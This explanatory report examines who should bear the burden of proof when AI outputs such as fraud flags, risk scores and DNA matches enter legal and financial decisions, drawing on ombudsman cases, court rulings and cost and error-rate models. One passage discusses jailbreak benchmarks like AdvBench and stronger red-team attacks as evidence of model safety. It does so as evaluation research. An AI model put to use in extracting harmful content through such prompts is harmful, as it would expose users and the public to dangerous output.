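# Who should bear the burden of proof when AI outputs enter consequential decisions

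## What a burden of proof is, and who can carry it

A burden of proof is a rule that determines who has to produce evidence about a disputed fact, who has to convince the court or official making the decision, and who loses if the fact stays uncertain. Courts have long applied such rules to witnesses and documents. They and other decision-makers now have to apply them to the outputs of AI systems, such as a risk score in a sentencing file, a fraud alert on a bank account, or a program's match between two DNA samples. Someone has to bear the risk that an output is wrong in a way nobody involved can detect.

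On 1 October 2025 the security system of Kroo, a British bank, flagged a customer's standing order as possible fraud. The customer, Mr H, had been making the payment for some time, to an account in his own name. Kroo restricted his whole account from 3.20 am until 5.07 pm, and he had to make eleven payments by hand. He complained to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British customers and financial firms, and lost. In *DRN-6048841* (2026), the ombudsman accepted that the flag was wrong but would not find that the system had malfunctioned, because every such system sometimes stops a genuine payment. The decision contains no explanation of why the system flagged this payment. Kroo did not have to give one, and Mr H could hardly have done so.

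Mr H cleared the matter up by confirming that the payment was genuine. Suppose instead that the bank had closed his account because its system flagged him as a fraudster, and that neither side could explain why it had. A rule could require the bank to prove that he committed fraud, or at least that its system is usually right. It could instead require him to prove his innocence, or to find the fault in software he has never seen. Versions of most of these rules are in force somewhere.

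### Persuasion, production and the standard of proof

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two duties. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. The burden of production is the duty to put forward enough evidence for the decision-maker to consider a question. Different parties can bear them. In some American jurisdictions, according to the evidence treatise that contains *§ 4.05 Key Points*, a defendant who pleads self-defence must first produce some evidence of it, and the prosecution must then persuade the jury that it was not self-defence.

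The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) shows that the burden of persuasion alone can decide a case. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities objected to the education plan that a Maryland school district had offered him, and sought the cost of a private school. An administrative judge thought the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence in exact balance and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, under the ordinary rule that whoever asks for relief must justify it. It also noted that very few cases end in exact balance. With an AI output, though, evidence is more likely to be missing than evenly balanced, and the burden of persuasion settles those cases too.

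In *Rhesa Shipping Co SA v Edmonds (The Popi M)* (1985), nobody could explain a hole in a ship's hull. The trial judge felt bound to choose between two theories, although he thought both at least extremely improbable. The House of Lords held that he could have remained in doubt, in which case the shipowners, who bore the burden of proof, had failed to discharge it. Similarly, a tribunal that cannot learn why a fraud detector raised a flag does not need to invent a reason, as long as it knows who had the burden of supplying one.

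The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be. In American civil cases it is usually "preponderance of the evidence", or more likely than not. The U.S. Supreme Court's *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025) reserves higher standards for cases where a statute or the Constitution requires one, and for a few where the government takes unusually coercive action against a person, such as removing citizenship. The workers in that case wanted their employer held to a higher standard, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The Court refused, noting that employers have a similar advantage in discrimination suits, where the ordinary standard applies. So in American law, a party's control of the evidence does not by itself raise the standard that party must meet.

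Some standards of proof fall between the familiar ones. British banks can record a customer as a fraudster on a shared database. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-6276164* explains that to do so they need more than suspicion, though not proof beyond reasonable doubt, and evidence they could confidently take to the police.

These rules also apply only to "facts in issue", the facts that a claim or defence legally requires, as the UK Supreme Court explained in *Shagang v HNA* (2020), a dispute over unpaid hire for a ship. The law treats each of these facts as all or nothing, either true or false. A fact that merely makes a fact in issue more or less probable needs no separate proof, and the judge decides how much weight to give it. The judge in *Shagang* could therefore give less weight to certain confessions because torture was a real possibility, even though nobody had proved torture.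 The same principle applies to an AI output that is one piece of evidence among several. It may not need to be proved correct, and doubts about it reduce its weight. But if a rule admits the output only when it is reliable, the law treats its reliability as all or nothing too.

### What a presumption changes

A rebuttable presumption is a fact that the decision-maker treats as true until someone produces evidence against it. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 301, which covers civil cases in US federal courts, a presumption shifts the burden of production to the party it works against but leaves the burden of persuasion and the standard of proof unchanged. Under Idaho Rule of Evidence 301, the opposing party meets its burden by offering evidence from which reasonable minds could conclude that the presumed fact is false. Otherwise, the court must treat the fact as proved. Under Indiana Rule of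 Evidence 301, a presumption keeps its effect even after contrary evidence has come in, so a modest showing may not overcome it.

Suppose a legislature presumed, on the federal model, that banks' fraud detectors are reliable. A customer who suspected a fault would have to produce some evidence of it, perhaps a run of genuine payments that the system had stopped. If she is suing the bank, the presumption adds little, because she already had the burden of persuasion and would have lost without evidence anyway. If the bank has to justify its action, the presumption matters a good deal, because the bank doesn't have to prove anything about the system until somebody casts doubt on it. Statutes can go further and shift the burden of persuasion too, in which case the presumption also decides the outcome when the evidence is evenly balanced.

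### The parties and the outputs

The developer builds the AI system and places it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses it to make or support decisions, here the bank, which may have bought its detector or built its own. The affected person is the customer. The proponent is whoever offers an output for others to rely on. This is usually the deployer, but it can also be a prosecutor with a DNA match or a customer who brings an AI analysis of his own bank records. Sometimes a developer must convince a regulator before selling a system, and sometimes the regulator must prove a breach before imposing a penalty.

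Proof can be harder to obtain when the deployer bought the system from another company. Cen, Ismael and Zheng (2026) point out in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* that a developer who is not a party to the lawsuit has stronger protection against orders to disclose. A customer who sues a bank that bought its system may find that the evidence belongs to a company that is not part of the lawsuit.

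AI outputs include scores, such as an estimate of the chance that a defendant will reoffend, and classifications, such as a fraud flag. They also include forensic matches, which indicate how strongly a sample points to a particular person. Generated analyses, such as a language model's summary of a case file, are harder to handle because one document may hold dozens of assertions, each of them right or wrong on its own. This report covers all of these outputs when they enter a consequential decision, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effects, for example on liberty, benefits, work, credit or medical care.

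The parties may dispute whether an output entered the decision at all. If the deployer persuades the court that it did not, the question of whether the output was right does not arise. Canadian immigration authorities argued that Chinook, a tool that displays applicants' details to visa officers, was only an interface, and the court treated the way it presented information as immaterial. The insurer UnitedHealth likewise argued that its nH Predict model, which forecasts what care elderly patients need after leaving hospital, only guided physicians. The claim for breach of contract went ahead in that case because the company's policies had promised that physicians would decide.

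### Three arrangements

One arrangement, common in everyday automation, is to presume an output reliable until someone challenges it. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5873554* (2025), the British bank Lloyds had suspended Ms H's online and telephone banking in September 2024 after its fraud algorithms flagged a new standing order. About a year later the suspension was still in force because she had not telephoned the bank to confirm the payment, which she said she could not do. The ombudsman found no error, reasoning that a bank with so many customers cannot review every account by hand. The default, meaning the outcome that holds when nobody proves anything, was suspended access. India's central bank has proposed a narrower version, according to the Free Press Journal's *Bank Account Flagged Over Cyber Fraud, Will All Your Money Be Frozen?* (2026). Banks would freeze only the disputed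 money, and customers would have 20 days to prove their transactions before the matter went to the police.

The opposite arrangement allows no reliance until someone has shown that it is justified. For a whole system, this means validating it, by testing it against known correct answers under conditions like those of its use. Britain's National Fraud Database, run by Cifas, applies the same rule to individual accusations. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* let a member firm record a customer only if it has reasonable grounds to believe that fraud was committed or attempted. The evidence must be clear, relevant and rigorous, and the conduct must fit a listed type of case. With some exceptions, the firm must also have refused or withdrawn a product because of the fraud.

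The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5778011* (2026) shows the effect. Two people had reported Mr B to the payment firm Monese, alleging that he had taken £250 and £170 from them by fraud. He said they were friends repaying cash loans, which he could not document. The ombudsman had doubts about the friends but held that suspicion did not meet the standard, and ordered Monese to remove the marker. Mr B won without proving his loans, while Ms H lost even though nobody had shown that she had done anything wrong.

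Under a conditional arrangement, one side must first show something, and the burden of proof then moves to the other. Under *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* (2017), which govern British payments, a customer need only deny having authorised a payment. The provider must then prove that the payment was authenticated, accurately recorded and free of technical breakdown. The provider's own record that someone used the card is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer agreed to the payment.

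A first showing can also be so demanding that the duty never shifts. Cen and colleagues reviewed lawsuits over automated systems and describe a "Catch-22" in which claimants need the evidence they are requesting to justify their request for it. They counted 24 proceedings in which the parties fought over the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-matching program, and courts declined to order disclosure in 21. Two conditional rules with the same wording can therefore have opposite effects, depending on how demanding the first showing is. Economists have formally modeled the choice of rule, and *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* treats it as a question of how to divide the task of presenting evidence.

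### When the proof comes, and what it is about

Requiring proof before use can catch a fault before it harms anyone, but every developer or deployer pays for it, including those whose systems are sound. Requiring proof only after a dispute costs nothing until somebody complains, but it depends on affected people noticing that something went wrong, and often they cannot. The Independent reported in 2023 that customers with a fraud marker frequently do not know why a bank closed their account or a lender refused them, because banks say they are unable to tell them.

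Proof can also concern either the system or a single output. In the Kroo decision, the output was wrong but the system was not at fault. Both can be true because a detector that stops one genuine payment in a thousand is performing normally when that payment is Mr H's. Likewise, a good record over many cases does not prove that a given output is right. *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case that Cen and colleagues discuss, concerned COMPAS, a commercial program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The defendant could see his score and check the answers and criminal history that went into it, but not how the program combined them. The court found this sufficient, partly because earlier studies had found the program reasonably accurate. It therefore accepted proof about the system in place of proof about his own score. The court also required a written warning that the scores rest on group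 data and that nobody had validated the program on Wisconsin's population.

### What AI changes

Litigants have long faced opponents who hold the evidence. The parents in *Schaffer* argued that the burden should fall on the school for this reason. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that Congress had already addressed the imbalance by letting parents see all the school's records and obtain an independent expert evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. Bank customers have much less access to the evidence. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN-5750606*, an investigator took the view that Santander need not explain how it decides when to block an account. In another of the Service's cases, *DRN-5824599*, the ombudsman kept some of NatWest's evidence from the customer, while telling him that the complaint could succeed only if the bank had done something wrong.

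Cen and colleagues list seven things that developers and deployers usually have and challengers lack: the model, the data, the documentation, the logs, expertise, computing power and technical infrastructure. A court can order a company to hand over the first four. The rest mostly cost money, and a claimant who wins access to a model may be unable to test it. Cen and colleagues see some room for bargaining, because good documentation and enough computing power can partly replace direct access to the model.

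In some cases nobody has the explanation. *Liability Regimes in the Age of AI* (Fernández Llorca, Charisi and colleagues, 2022) works through hypothetical accidents with cleaning robots, delivery drones and classroom robots. It considers what an expert would still struggle to prove if a cooperative defendant handed over documentation, training data and logs. Machine-learning systems are opaque and find statistical patterns that need not reflect causes, so even with this evidence it may stay unclear how a defect led to the harm. This weakens one common argument for moving the burden to the better-informed side. If the bank cannot recover the reason for a flag either, moving the burden will not produce the reason and will only change who bears the consequences of not having it.

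The evidence can also be lost. A developer may update or retire a model before anyone examines the version that made the decision, and a system that keeps learning in use changes without a new release. The Canadian authorities deleted Chinook's spreadsheets daily. Courts can respond, for example by letting the factfinder draw an unfavourable conclusion from missing evidence, but usually only if someone had a duty to keep it.

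Lastly, a fault in shared software can recur in every similar case, whereas a clerk's misjudgement affects only the cases that clerk handles. FST, a DNA program based on the same method as TrueAllele, left weakly informative parts of the DNA profile out of its calculation, which turned out to overstate the likelihood of guilt. An audit of the source code revealed this choice, which the published method had not disclosed. The audit was possible only because a court in an earlier case had ordered disclosure.

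Someone contesting a single result sees only one output and is unlikely to spot such a pattern, so it matters whether people can bring their claims together. Two Black homeowners sued the insurer State Farm, alleging that it scrutinised Black customers' claims more heavily. To proceed as a class, they needed a common policy or practice. State Farm acknowledged using almost two dozen automated or rule-based tools to route claims and look for fraud, but argued that individual employees made the decisions. If that argument succeeds, each homeowner has to prove the case alone.

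## How costs and error rates bear on the choice of default

A bank may hold up a customer's payment because its system flagged her, and a prosecutor may later offer the same flag as evidence at her trial for fraud. If the flag is wrong, she loses an afternoon in the first case and may lose her liberty in the second. Anyone choosing a default has to estimate how much harm such mistakes do, how often they will happen, and how much it costs to check whether an output is right, because somebody has to pay for the evidence.

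### How sure is sure enough

Let p be the probability that an output is right, C_a the cost of accepting a wrong output, and C_r the cost of rejecting a right one. Someone who relies on the output faces an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_a, because the output is wrong with probability 1 − p. Someone who rejects it faces an expected cost of p × C_r. Relying on it is cheaper when the first figure is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

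p > C_a / (C_a + C_r)

If the two mistakes cost the same, the threshold is one half, which is the ordinary civil standard of "more likely than not". Casey and Niblett, in *Problems with Probability*, use an urn to show why this keeps mistakes to a minimum. The urn holds 80 black balls and 20 white ones, and a player guesses the colour of each ball without looking. Guessing black every time gives 80 right answers. Guessing black 80 times and white 20 times gives about 68. (Casey and Niblett print 72, but the 64 and 4 correct guesses they start from add up to 68.)

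The probability of wrongdoing needed to justify acting on a flag depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes is, so the same flag can justify delaying a payment but fall far short of justifying a conviction. Suppose wrongly holding a payment costs a customer $10 worth of trouble, and missing a fraud costs $500. The threshold is 10/510, or about 2%, so the bank can sensibly hold payments even if nearly all the ones it holds are genuine. Now suppose the bank is considering putting the customer on a shared fraud register, which would cost an innocent person $5,000 in lost accounts and credit, while leaving a real fraudster off it still costs $500. The threshold rises to 5,000/5,500, or about 91%. If people think convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the criminal threshold is also about 91%, and at a ratio of 99 to one it is 99%.

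High stakes alone do not raise the threshold of proof. The legal economist Kaplow points out in *Burden of Proof* (2012) that they make wrongful acquittals worse as well as wrongful convictions, and that multiplying both harms by the same factor leaves the threshold unchanged. The demanding criminal standard needs the further premise, which Justice Harlan of the U.S. Supreme Court stated in 1970, that convicting an innocent person is worse than letting a guilty one go.

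The 50% rule also assumes that the AI's output is either right or wrong. Casey and Niblett imagine a cyclist, Pattie, who swerves to avoid a speeding delivery car and sues the delivery company for a million dollars. Software reads a grainy image of the licence plate and gives an 80% chance that the car belonged to one of the company's drivers. The car either belonged to one of them or did not, and a court can treat 80% as enough. Other software compares the driver's working conditions with past judgments and gives an 80% chance that a court would class him as an employee, which would make the company liable. No hidden fact settles that question. The figure means that courts would class 80 of every 100 such drivers as employees, whereas a court applying the 50% rule would class all 100 that way. The rule would also change settlements. Claims with a 49% and a 51% chance of success now settle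 for similar sums, but under the rule the first would be worth nothing and the second the full million. Casey and Niblett consider letting software decide only cases below 5% or above 95%, though they see no obvious place to draw those lines.

### Who can prove it more cheaply

The threshold rule needs a value for p, and p is usually what the parties are arguing about. In *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (1997), Bruce Hay and Kathryn Spier ask which side should have to pay for the evidence. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production, which they separate from how convincing the evidence must be. They assume that both sides know what the evidence contains, that it settles the question, and that presenting it costs little compared with what is at stake.

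Suppose an affected person says an output is wrong, the company that used it says it is right, and the person has the burden of proof. The company will present no evidence, because it wins without any if the output is right, and evidence would only hurt its case if the output is wrong. The person will present evidence only if the output is wrong, since otherwise she would pay for evidence and still lose. If x is the share of outputs that are wrong and c_p is her cost of proof, this rule costs x·c_p per decision on average. If the company has the burden instead, the person presents nothing, and the company presents evidence only when the output is right. If c_d is the company's cost of proof, the average cost is (1 − x)·c_d.

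Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong (x = 0.05), and proving its case costs the person c_p = $8,000 or the company c_d = $1,000. Putting the burden on the person costs an average of 0.05 × 8,000 = $400 per decision, and putting it on the company costs 0.95 × 1,000 = $950. The burden should therefore fall on the person, even though proof costs her eight times as much, because she would need it in only 5% of decisions. At these costs, the burden should move to the company only if more than one output in nine is wrong.

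Evidence that something went wrong can push a case past that point. Hay and Spier give the example of a surgical instrument left inside a patient, which careful surgeons almost never do, so courts make the surgeon explain. In the AI example, the person would need a sign that is about 2.4 times as likely to appear when the output is wrong as when it is right. A record of recent errors in similar cases might be enough. This is an economic reason for the conditional arrangement, and the strength of the first showing it requires depends on the costs and the error rate. In Hay and Spier's illustration, where plaintiffs pay 50% more than defendants for evidence and 90% of people obey the law, the sign would have to be six times as likely when the defendant broke the law as when the defendant obeyed it.

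The $1,000 figure assumes that the company gathers separate evidence for each output, but it may be able to reuse its evidence. Suppose it spends $200,000 on one validation study and relies on it in 10,000 decisions. Giving the company the burden then costs an average of $20 per decision, since the company pays for the study whether or not a given output is right. Leaving the burden on the person costs an average of $400, so the burden should now fall on the company. Over all 10,000 decisions, the company would spend $200,000 on the study, whereas people would spend $4 million on 500 separate proofs at $8,000 each.

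The break-even point is about 500 decisions, so the argument is weak for a small firm with its own software and very strong for a developer that sells to hundreds of deployers. But a shared study may not apply to every deployer, because a system can perform differently on a different population. If every deployer needs its own test, the cost per decision depends on that deployer's size.

### Where the assumptions fail

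Hay and Spier's calculation treats every decision as a dispute, but people do not contest outputs at random. *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, a companion article by Hay, argues that if people always knew whether they had a good claim, and every dispute went to trial, nobody would bring a bad one. The burden could then rest on the defendant at no cost, because he would never have a good defence to prove. Hay finds two reasons for putting the burden on the claimant instead. She may not know whether her claim is good, or she may know that it is bad and hope for a settlement. A defendant who would have to spend $25 to defeat a baseless claim will pay up to $25 to settle it.

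People who challenge a score they cannot inspect are likely to be unsure of their claims. Opacity therefore gives some support to both sides, because it makes good challenges harder to prove and mistaken ones more common. Still, disputed decisions can be wrong far more often than decisions in general. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the American public insurance for older people, plans can refuse to approve a treatment in advance. According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The figures cover all refusals, whether or not software was involved. If 80% of disputed outputs were wrong, placing the burden on the person would cost $6,400 per dispute and placing it on the company would cost $200,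 even without a shared study.

The same figures show how many errors can remain when only challenged decisions are reviewed. Appeals corrected about 9% of all refusals. If only one in ten of the refusals that nobody appealed was also wrong, then almost as many errors stood as the insurers corrected. The true number can't be inferred from the appeals, because people presumably appeal the refusals that look worst, and insurers may reverse a refusal because of documents they had not seen before. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* reports that appeals succeeded 67% of the time in Medicare Advantage, 47% in the privately managed plans of Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in plans sold on the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces.

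Some people stay silent because they do not know that the output was wrong, and others because proving it costs too much. In Hay's model, a party presents evidence only if her estimated chance of success, multiplied by the amount at stake, exceeds the cost of proof. If proof costs $8,000, a person who is certain to win will drop any claim worth less than $8,000, and one who gives herself an even chance will drop any claim worth less than $16,000. If each wrong output costs its victim $3,000, nobody spends anything on evidence, but Hay also counts the cost of wrong results. At a 5% error rate, that is 0.05 × $3,000 = $150 per decision, which is less than the $950 a company would spend to prove each output separately but much more than the $20 per decision for a shared study.

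Like the studies that the court accepted in *Loomis*, the shared study is proof about the system only. The company can produce it in all 10,000 cases, including the 500 in which the output is wrong. If the study is enough to win, those 500 people lose unless they prove the error themselves, again at a cost of $8,000 each. The $20 per decision pays for proof that the system is fit to rely on, but an answer about one person costs $1,000. The company could run the study first and then re-examine any output that someone contests. If one person in ten objects, this costs 20 + 100 = $120 per decision, still well below $400. It does not help people who never learn that there is something to contest.

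### What the burden does to conduct

The discussion so far has taken the error rate as fixed. Kaplow argues against setting a standard of proof this way, because the standard changes what people do before any dispute arises. Demanding less evidence for liability deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court might mistake for them, an effect he calls chilling. He would set the standard by estimating how many acts of each kind would stop if it were slightly lower, and weighing what society would gain or lose from losing each kind. Weak evidence should then be enough when the harm is severe and easy to deter and little useful activity is at risk, and strong evidence should be required when the opposite holds.

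For an AI system, the harmful act might be selling a badly tested detector, and the harmless one selling a sound detector that has made an unlucky error. A court can know whether the claimant's case is more likely than not and still know almost nothing about how many developers of each kind would change their behaviour. Kaplow also shows that a stricter standard of proof can harm the people it is meant to protect. It weakens deterrence, and where authorities investigate after something has gone wrong, that means more harm, more investigations and possibly more innocent people found liable. He concedes that the data needed to set standards in this way are not readily available.

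Kaplow's prescription differs when an official decides whether to allow a future activity, such as the sale of a drug. Past conduct is then no longer the main concern, and the reasoning comes close to the threshold rule. A regulator may approve a drug that helps fewer than half of patients if the benefit is large and the side effects are mild. The conduct argument therefore matters most when deciding liability after harm, while the threshold rule matters most when deciding whether to permit something before it is used.

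Kaplow is concerned with how strong the evidence must be, and economists disagree about whether it also matters who must bring it. Under Hay and Spier's assumptions, it does not affect care, because a careless defendant loses and a careful one wins whoever has the burden, provided the law demands a sensible level of care. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds that it does matter. Surprisingly, when the dispute is about one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentive. In a dispute over a developer's testing, the burden would then fall on the affected person. But if she cannot afford the evidence, or does not know that she needs it, the developer has little to fear.

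Putting the burden on the party that knows more also encourages it to disclose what it knows. Hay and Spier imagine a videotape that both sides have seen and whose authenticity nobody disputes. If everyone knows that the court will rule for the plaintiff when it sees no tape, a defendant whose tape helps him will show it. The court can then infer from a missing tape that the tape would have hurt the defendant, however high the standard of proof. Lawyers call a rule that relies on this incentive to disclose an information-forcing default. Under such a rule for AI, a company could not rely on its system until it had disclosed the error rate. Companies with low error rates would publish them, and buyers and courts would infer that the rest had higher ones.

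A company's failure to produce evidence suggests that its system is faulty only if the evidence exists and is cheap to produce. If assembling the records for a $400 claim costs $1,000, a company with a sound system will stay silent too. A company may also prefer losing a case to revealing its source code. If it has never tested the system, it has nothing to disclose, and the default can only give it a reason to start testing, which not every developer will do.

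### The error rate of the alternative

The main argument against a strict default is that when an organisation rejects an AI output, somebody usually still has to make the decision, and that person also makes mistakes. Suppose a tool is wrong in 5% of cases and the staff it would replace are wrong in 12%, and their mistakes are equally harmful. Keeping the tool out until someone proves it reliable means 1,200 errors in every 10,000 decisions instead of 500. Few organisations have ever had to validate their staff in the same way. Casey and Niblett write that there is significant evidence of AI outperforming people at prediction, and cite work going back to a 1996 comparison of clinical judgment with mechanical prediction. Delay also causes harm, and they note that the average civil case in 2020 took 637 days in France and 674 in Italy.

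The argument depends on knowing that the tool is better than the staff, and general evidence about prediction does not establish that for any particular product. Suppose that two in three tools have the 5% error rate, the third is wrong 20% of the time, and nobody can tell them apart without a study. An untested tool then has an average error rate of 10%, which is still below the staff's 12%. If a strict default keeps the tool out of use during a six-month study, an organisation that makes 10,000 decisions a year will make about 100 extra errors. Afterwards it can use the good tools and reject the bad ones, which lowers the average error rate to about 7.3% and prevents about 133 errors every six months compared with using an untested tool.

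With these invented figures, requiring proof before use makes up for the delay within a year of starting the study, and a $200,000 study prevents about 267 errors in each later year. For a clinic that makes 40 such decisions a year, the same study would prevent about one error a year. Requiring each clinic to run its own study would keep the tool out, so a strict default makes sense for such clinics only if the developer runs one study for many clinics with similar patients.

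## What it takes to show that an AI output is reliable

For most AI outputs, the best evidence a party with the burden of proof can offer is a validation study. In 2016 PCAST, a council of scientists and engineers that advised the US president, said that a validation study of a forensic method like fingerprint comparison must test the method under conditions that suit its intended use and measure how often it reaches a wrong conclusion. In PCAST's view, training and experience cannot replace this measurement. Guesses about error rates can also be far off. PCAST cites an experiment in which mock jurors put the rate of false fingerprint matches at about one in 5.5 million, while the FBI's own studies pointed to one in several hundred.

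In *Artificial Intelligence as Evidence* (2021), Grimm, Grossman and Cormack distinguish between validity, which is how accurately a system does the task it was designed for, and reliability, which is how consistently it gives similar results in similar circumstances. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilograms too high is reliable but not valid. Courts usually mean both when they call evidence reliable, so the party with the burden of proof needs evidence of both.

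### Running the test

Suppose the bank from the earlier examples has to show that its fraud detector works. It begins by defining "fraud", which could mean only payments the customer never authorised, or could also include payments a swindler talked her into making. A detector may catch one kind well and the other badly. Definitions are a common weakness in AI testing. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

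The bank then needs cases like those the detector will be used on, ideally a random sample of its own recent payments. Data chosen because it is easy to get can mislead. Bean and colleagues give the example of maths questions from an exam that bans calculators. Because the examiners chose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, a model's score on these questions does not predict how well it handles larger numbers. At least 27% of the tests in the review relied partly on data that happened to be available, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

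Each case also needs a correct answer that does not come from the detector, and getting one is usually the expensive part. A bank's staff mostly investigate the payments that the detector stopped, so they learn much more about its false alarms than about the frauds it missed. To estimate how many it missed, the bank has to investigate a sample of payments that nobody flagged. The answers may also be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes a customer-service test whose answer key contained errors. The key marked some correct solutions wrong, so AI agents that were confident in those solutions looked overconfident.

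A bank testing a fraud detector can count two kinds of error. A false positive is a genuine payment that the detector flags, and a false negative is a fraud that it misses. Sensitivity is the share of frauds that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of genuine payments that it lets through. The bank has to report both sensitivity and specificity, because a useless detector can still have high accuracy. If one payment in a hundred is fraudulent, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate.

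### How much uncertainty remains

If the detector catches 95 of 100 frauds in the test, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 89% to 98%. Enlarging the random sample narrows this range slowly, since 10,000 payments contain only about 100 frauds. The bank can add known frauds to the sample to estimate sensitivity more precisely, as long as nobody mistakes the share of fraud in the test for the real share.

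Even an error-free test leaves uncertainty about the true error rate. If that rate were 1%, a system would still have about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of getting through 300 independent trials without an error. So 300 clean trials give a 95% upper bound of about 1%, and a system that passed them all could still be wrong once in every hundred uses. In general, the bound after n clean trials is about 3/n, known as the rule of three, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% when n × p is close to 3, where p is the true error rate. Thirty clean trials are consistent with a 10% error rate, and it takes 3,000 to bring the bound down to 0.1%. The trials must be independent, so 300 rewordings of one question don't count as 300 trials.

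Testing becomes impractical as errors get rarer. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts that try to get harmful content out of a model. If a model resists all 520, the odds that it gives in to 0.5% of such prompts rather than 1% rise by a factor of about 14. The odds that it gives in to 0.05% rather than 0.1% rise by a factor of only 1.3. Kaur concludes that below a certain rate no affordable benchmark can certify a model, and other evidence is needed. One alternative is a more skilful attack that nearly always succeeds against an unsafe model and nearly always fails against a safe one. A few failures of such an attack are stronger evidence of safety than thousands of ordinary prompts.

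Only 16% of the AI tests in Bean and colleagues' review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes how a model did on a test's particular questions from an estimate of how it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The estimate is less certain, so two models can differ clearly on a test without good evidence that they differ beyond it. Someone who relies on an output in a new case needs the estimate.

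The bank should then repeat the analysis for each group of customers whom errors might affect differently. A detector that clears 95% of genuine payments overall might clear 96% of those from nine-tenths of customers but only 86% of those from the other tenth, perhaps recent immigrants who send money abroad. People in the smaller group would suffer false alarms three and a half times as often. Guarantees are also weaker for small groups, because the rule of three applies to each subgroup, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for side effects that nobody in a drug trial suffered. If 3,000 test cases produce no errors but only 60 of them involve customers over the age of 80, the upper bound on the error rate for those customers is 5%.

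### What a flag is worth

Suppose the study shows that the detector has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The base rate, meaning the share of payments that are fraudulent, is 1%. Of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 95 of them. The other 9,900 are genuine, and the detector wrongly flags 5% of them, or 495. Of its 590 flags, 95 are correct, or about 16%.

People often confuse the 5% of genuine payments that are flagged with the share of flags that are mistaken, which here is 84%. Lawyers call this mistake the transposed conditional. The National Academies' *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025), written for American judges, illustrates it with a bloodstain of a type that 30% of people have. An innocent person has a 30% chance of matching the stain, but it doesn't follow that someone who matches has a 30% chance of being innocent. In a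 city of a million, 300,000 people match, and nearly all of them are innocent.

The likelihood ratio measures how much the flag changes the odds of fraud, separately from the base rate. It is the chance of a flag if the payment is fraudulent divided by the chance of a flag if it is genuine, here 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds of fraud are 1 to 99 before the flag, so multiplying by 19 gives 19 to 99, which is again a probability of 16%. If other evidence had already made fraud as likely as not, the same flag would raise the probability to 95%.

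| Figure | In the example | What a judge or official learns from it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95% | How much of the fraud the system catches |
| False positive rate | 5% | How many honest customers will have to clear their names |
| Share of flags that are right | 16% | How likely a flagged payment is to be fraudulent when there is no other evidence |
| Likelihood ratio | 19 | How far a flag should shift a view that already rests on other evidence |

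An official who runs a screening programme needs the first three figures, because they determine how many people the programme will help and how many it will trouble. A judge with one defendant mostly needs the likelihood ratio and a sensible starting probability. If investigators found the defendant only because the system flagged him, the starting probability is the base rate for everyone the system screened, and the judge can't also count the flag as a prior reason to suspect him.

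With the costs assumed earlier, a bank could reasonably hold a payment at a 2% probability of fraud but needed about 91% to put a customer on a shared register. A flag that implies a 16% probability is enough for the first but far too low for the second. For the flag alone to raise the probability from a 1% base rate to 91%, its likelihood ratio would have to be about 990. With sensitivity still at 95%, the detector could then flag only about one genuine payment in a thousand. By the rule of three, the bank would need to test about 3,100 genuine payments without a false flag to show that the detector met this limit.

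### From the test to the case at hand

A good test result supports an output only if the system still works as it did in the test. The most familiar problem is a change of population. A detector that one bank validated on salaried customers may misjudge another bank's self-employed customers, whose income arrives irregularly. Hospitals had the same problem when they tried sepsis-prediction tools on new patients, and the court in *Loomis* warned of it with regard to Wisconsin's population. Proof of reliability must therefore include who took part in the test. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025) points out that pilots often take place in well-resourced hospitals and universities, while the systems are later used in places with fewer staff and worse networks.

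Using a system for a new purpose also undermines the evidence of its reliability, a problem Grimm and colleagues call "function creep". In a forensic example from the National Academies' guide, a method may be good enough to establish that two bullets came from the same make and model of gun, but not that they came from the same gun. Likewise, a company that has validated a score for deciding which claims to review first has not shown that the score is a reliable basis for refusing them.

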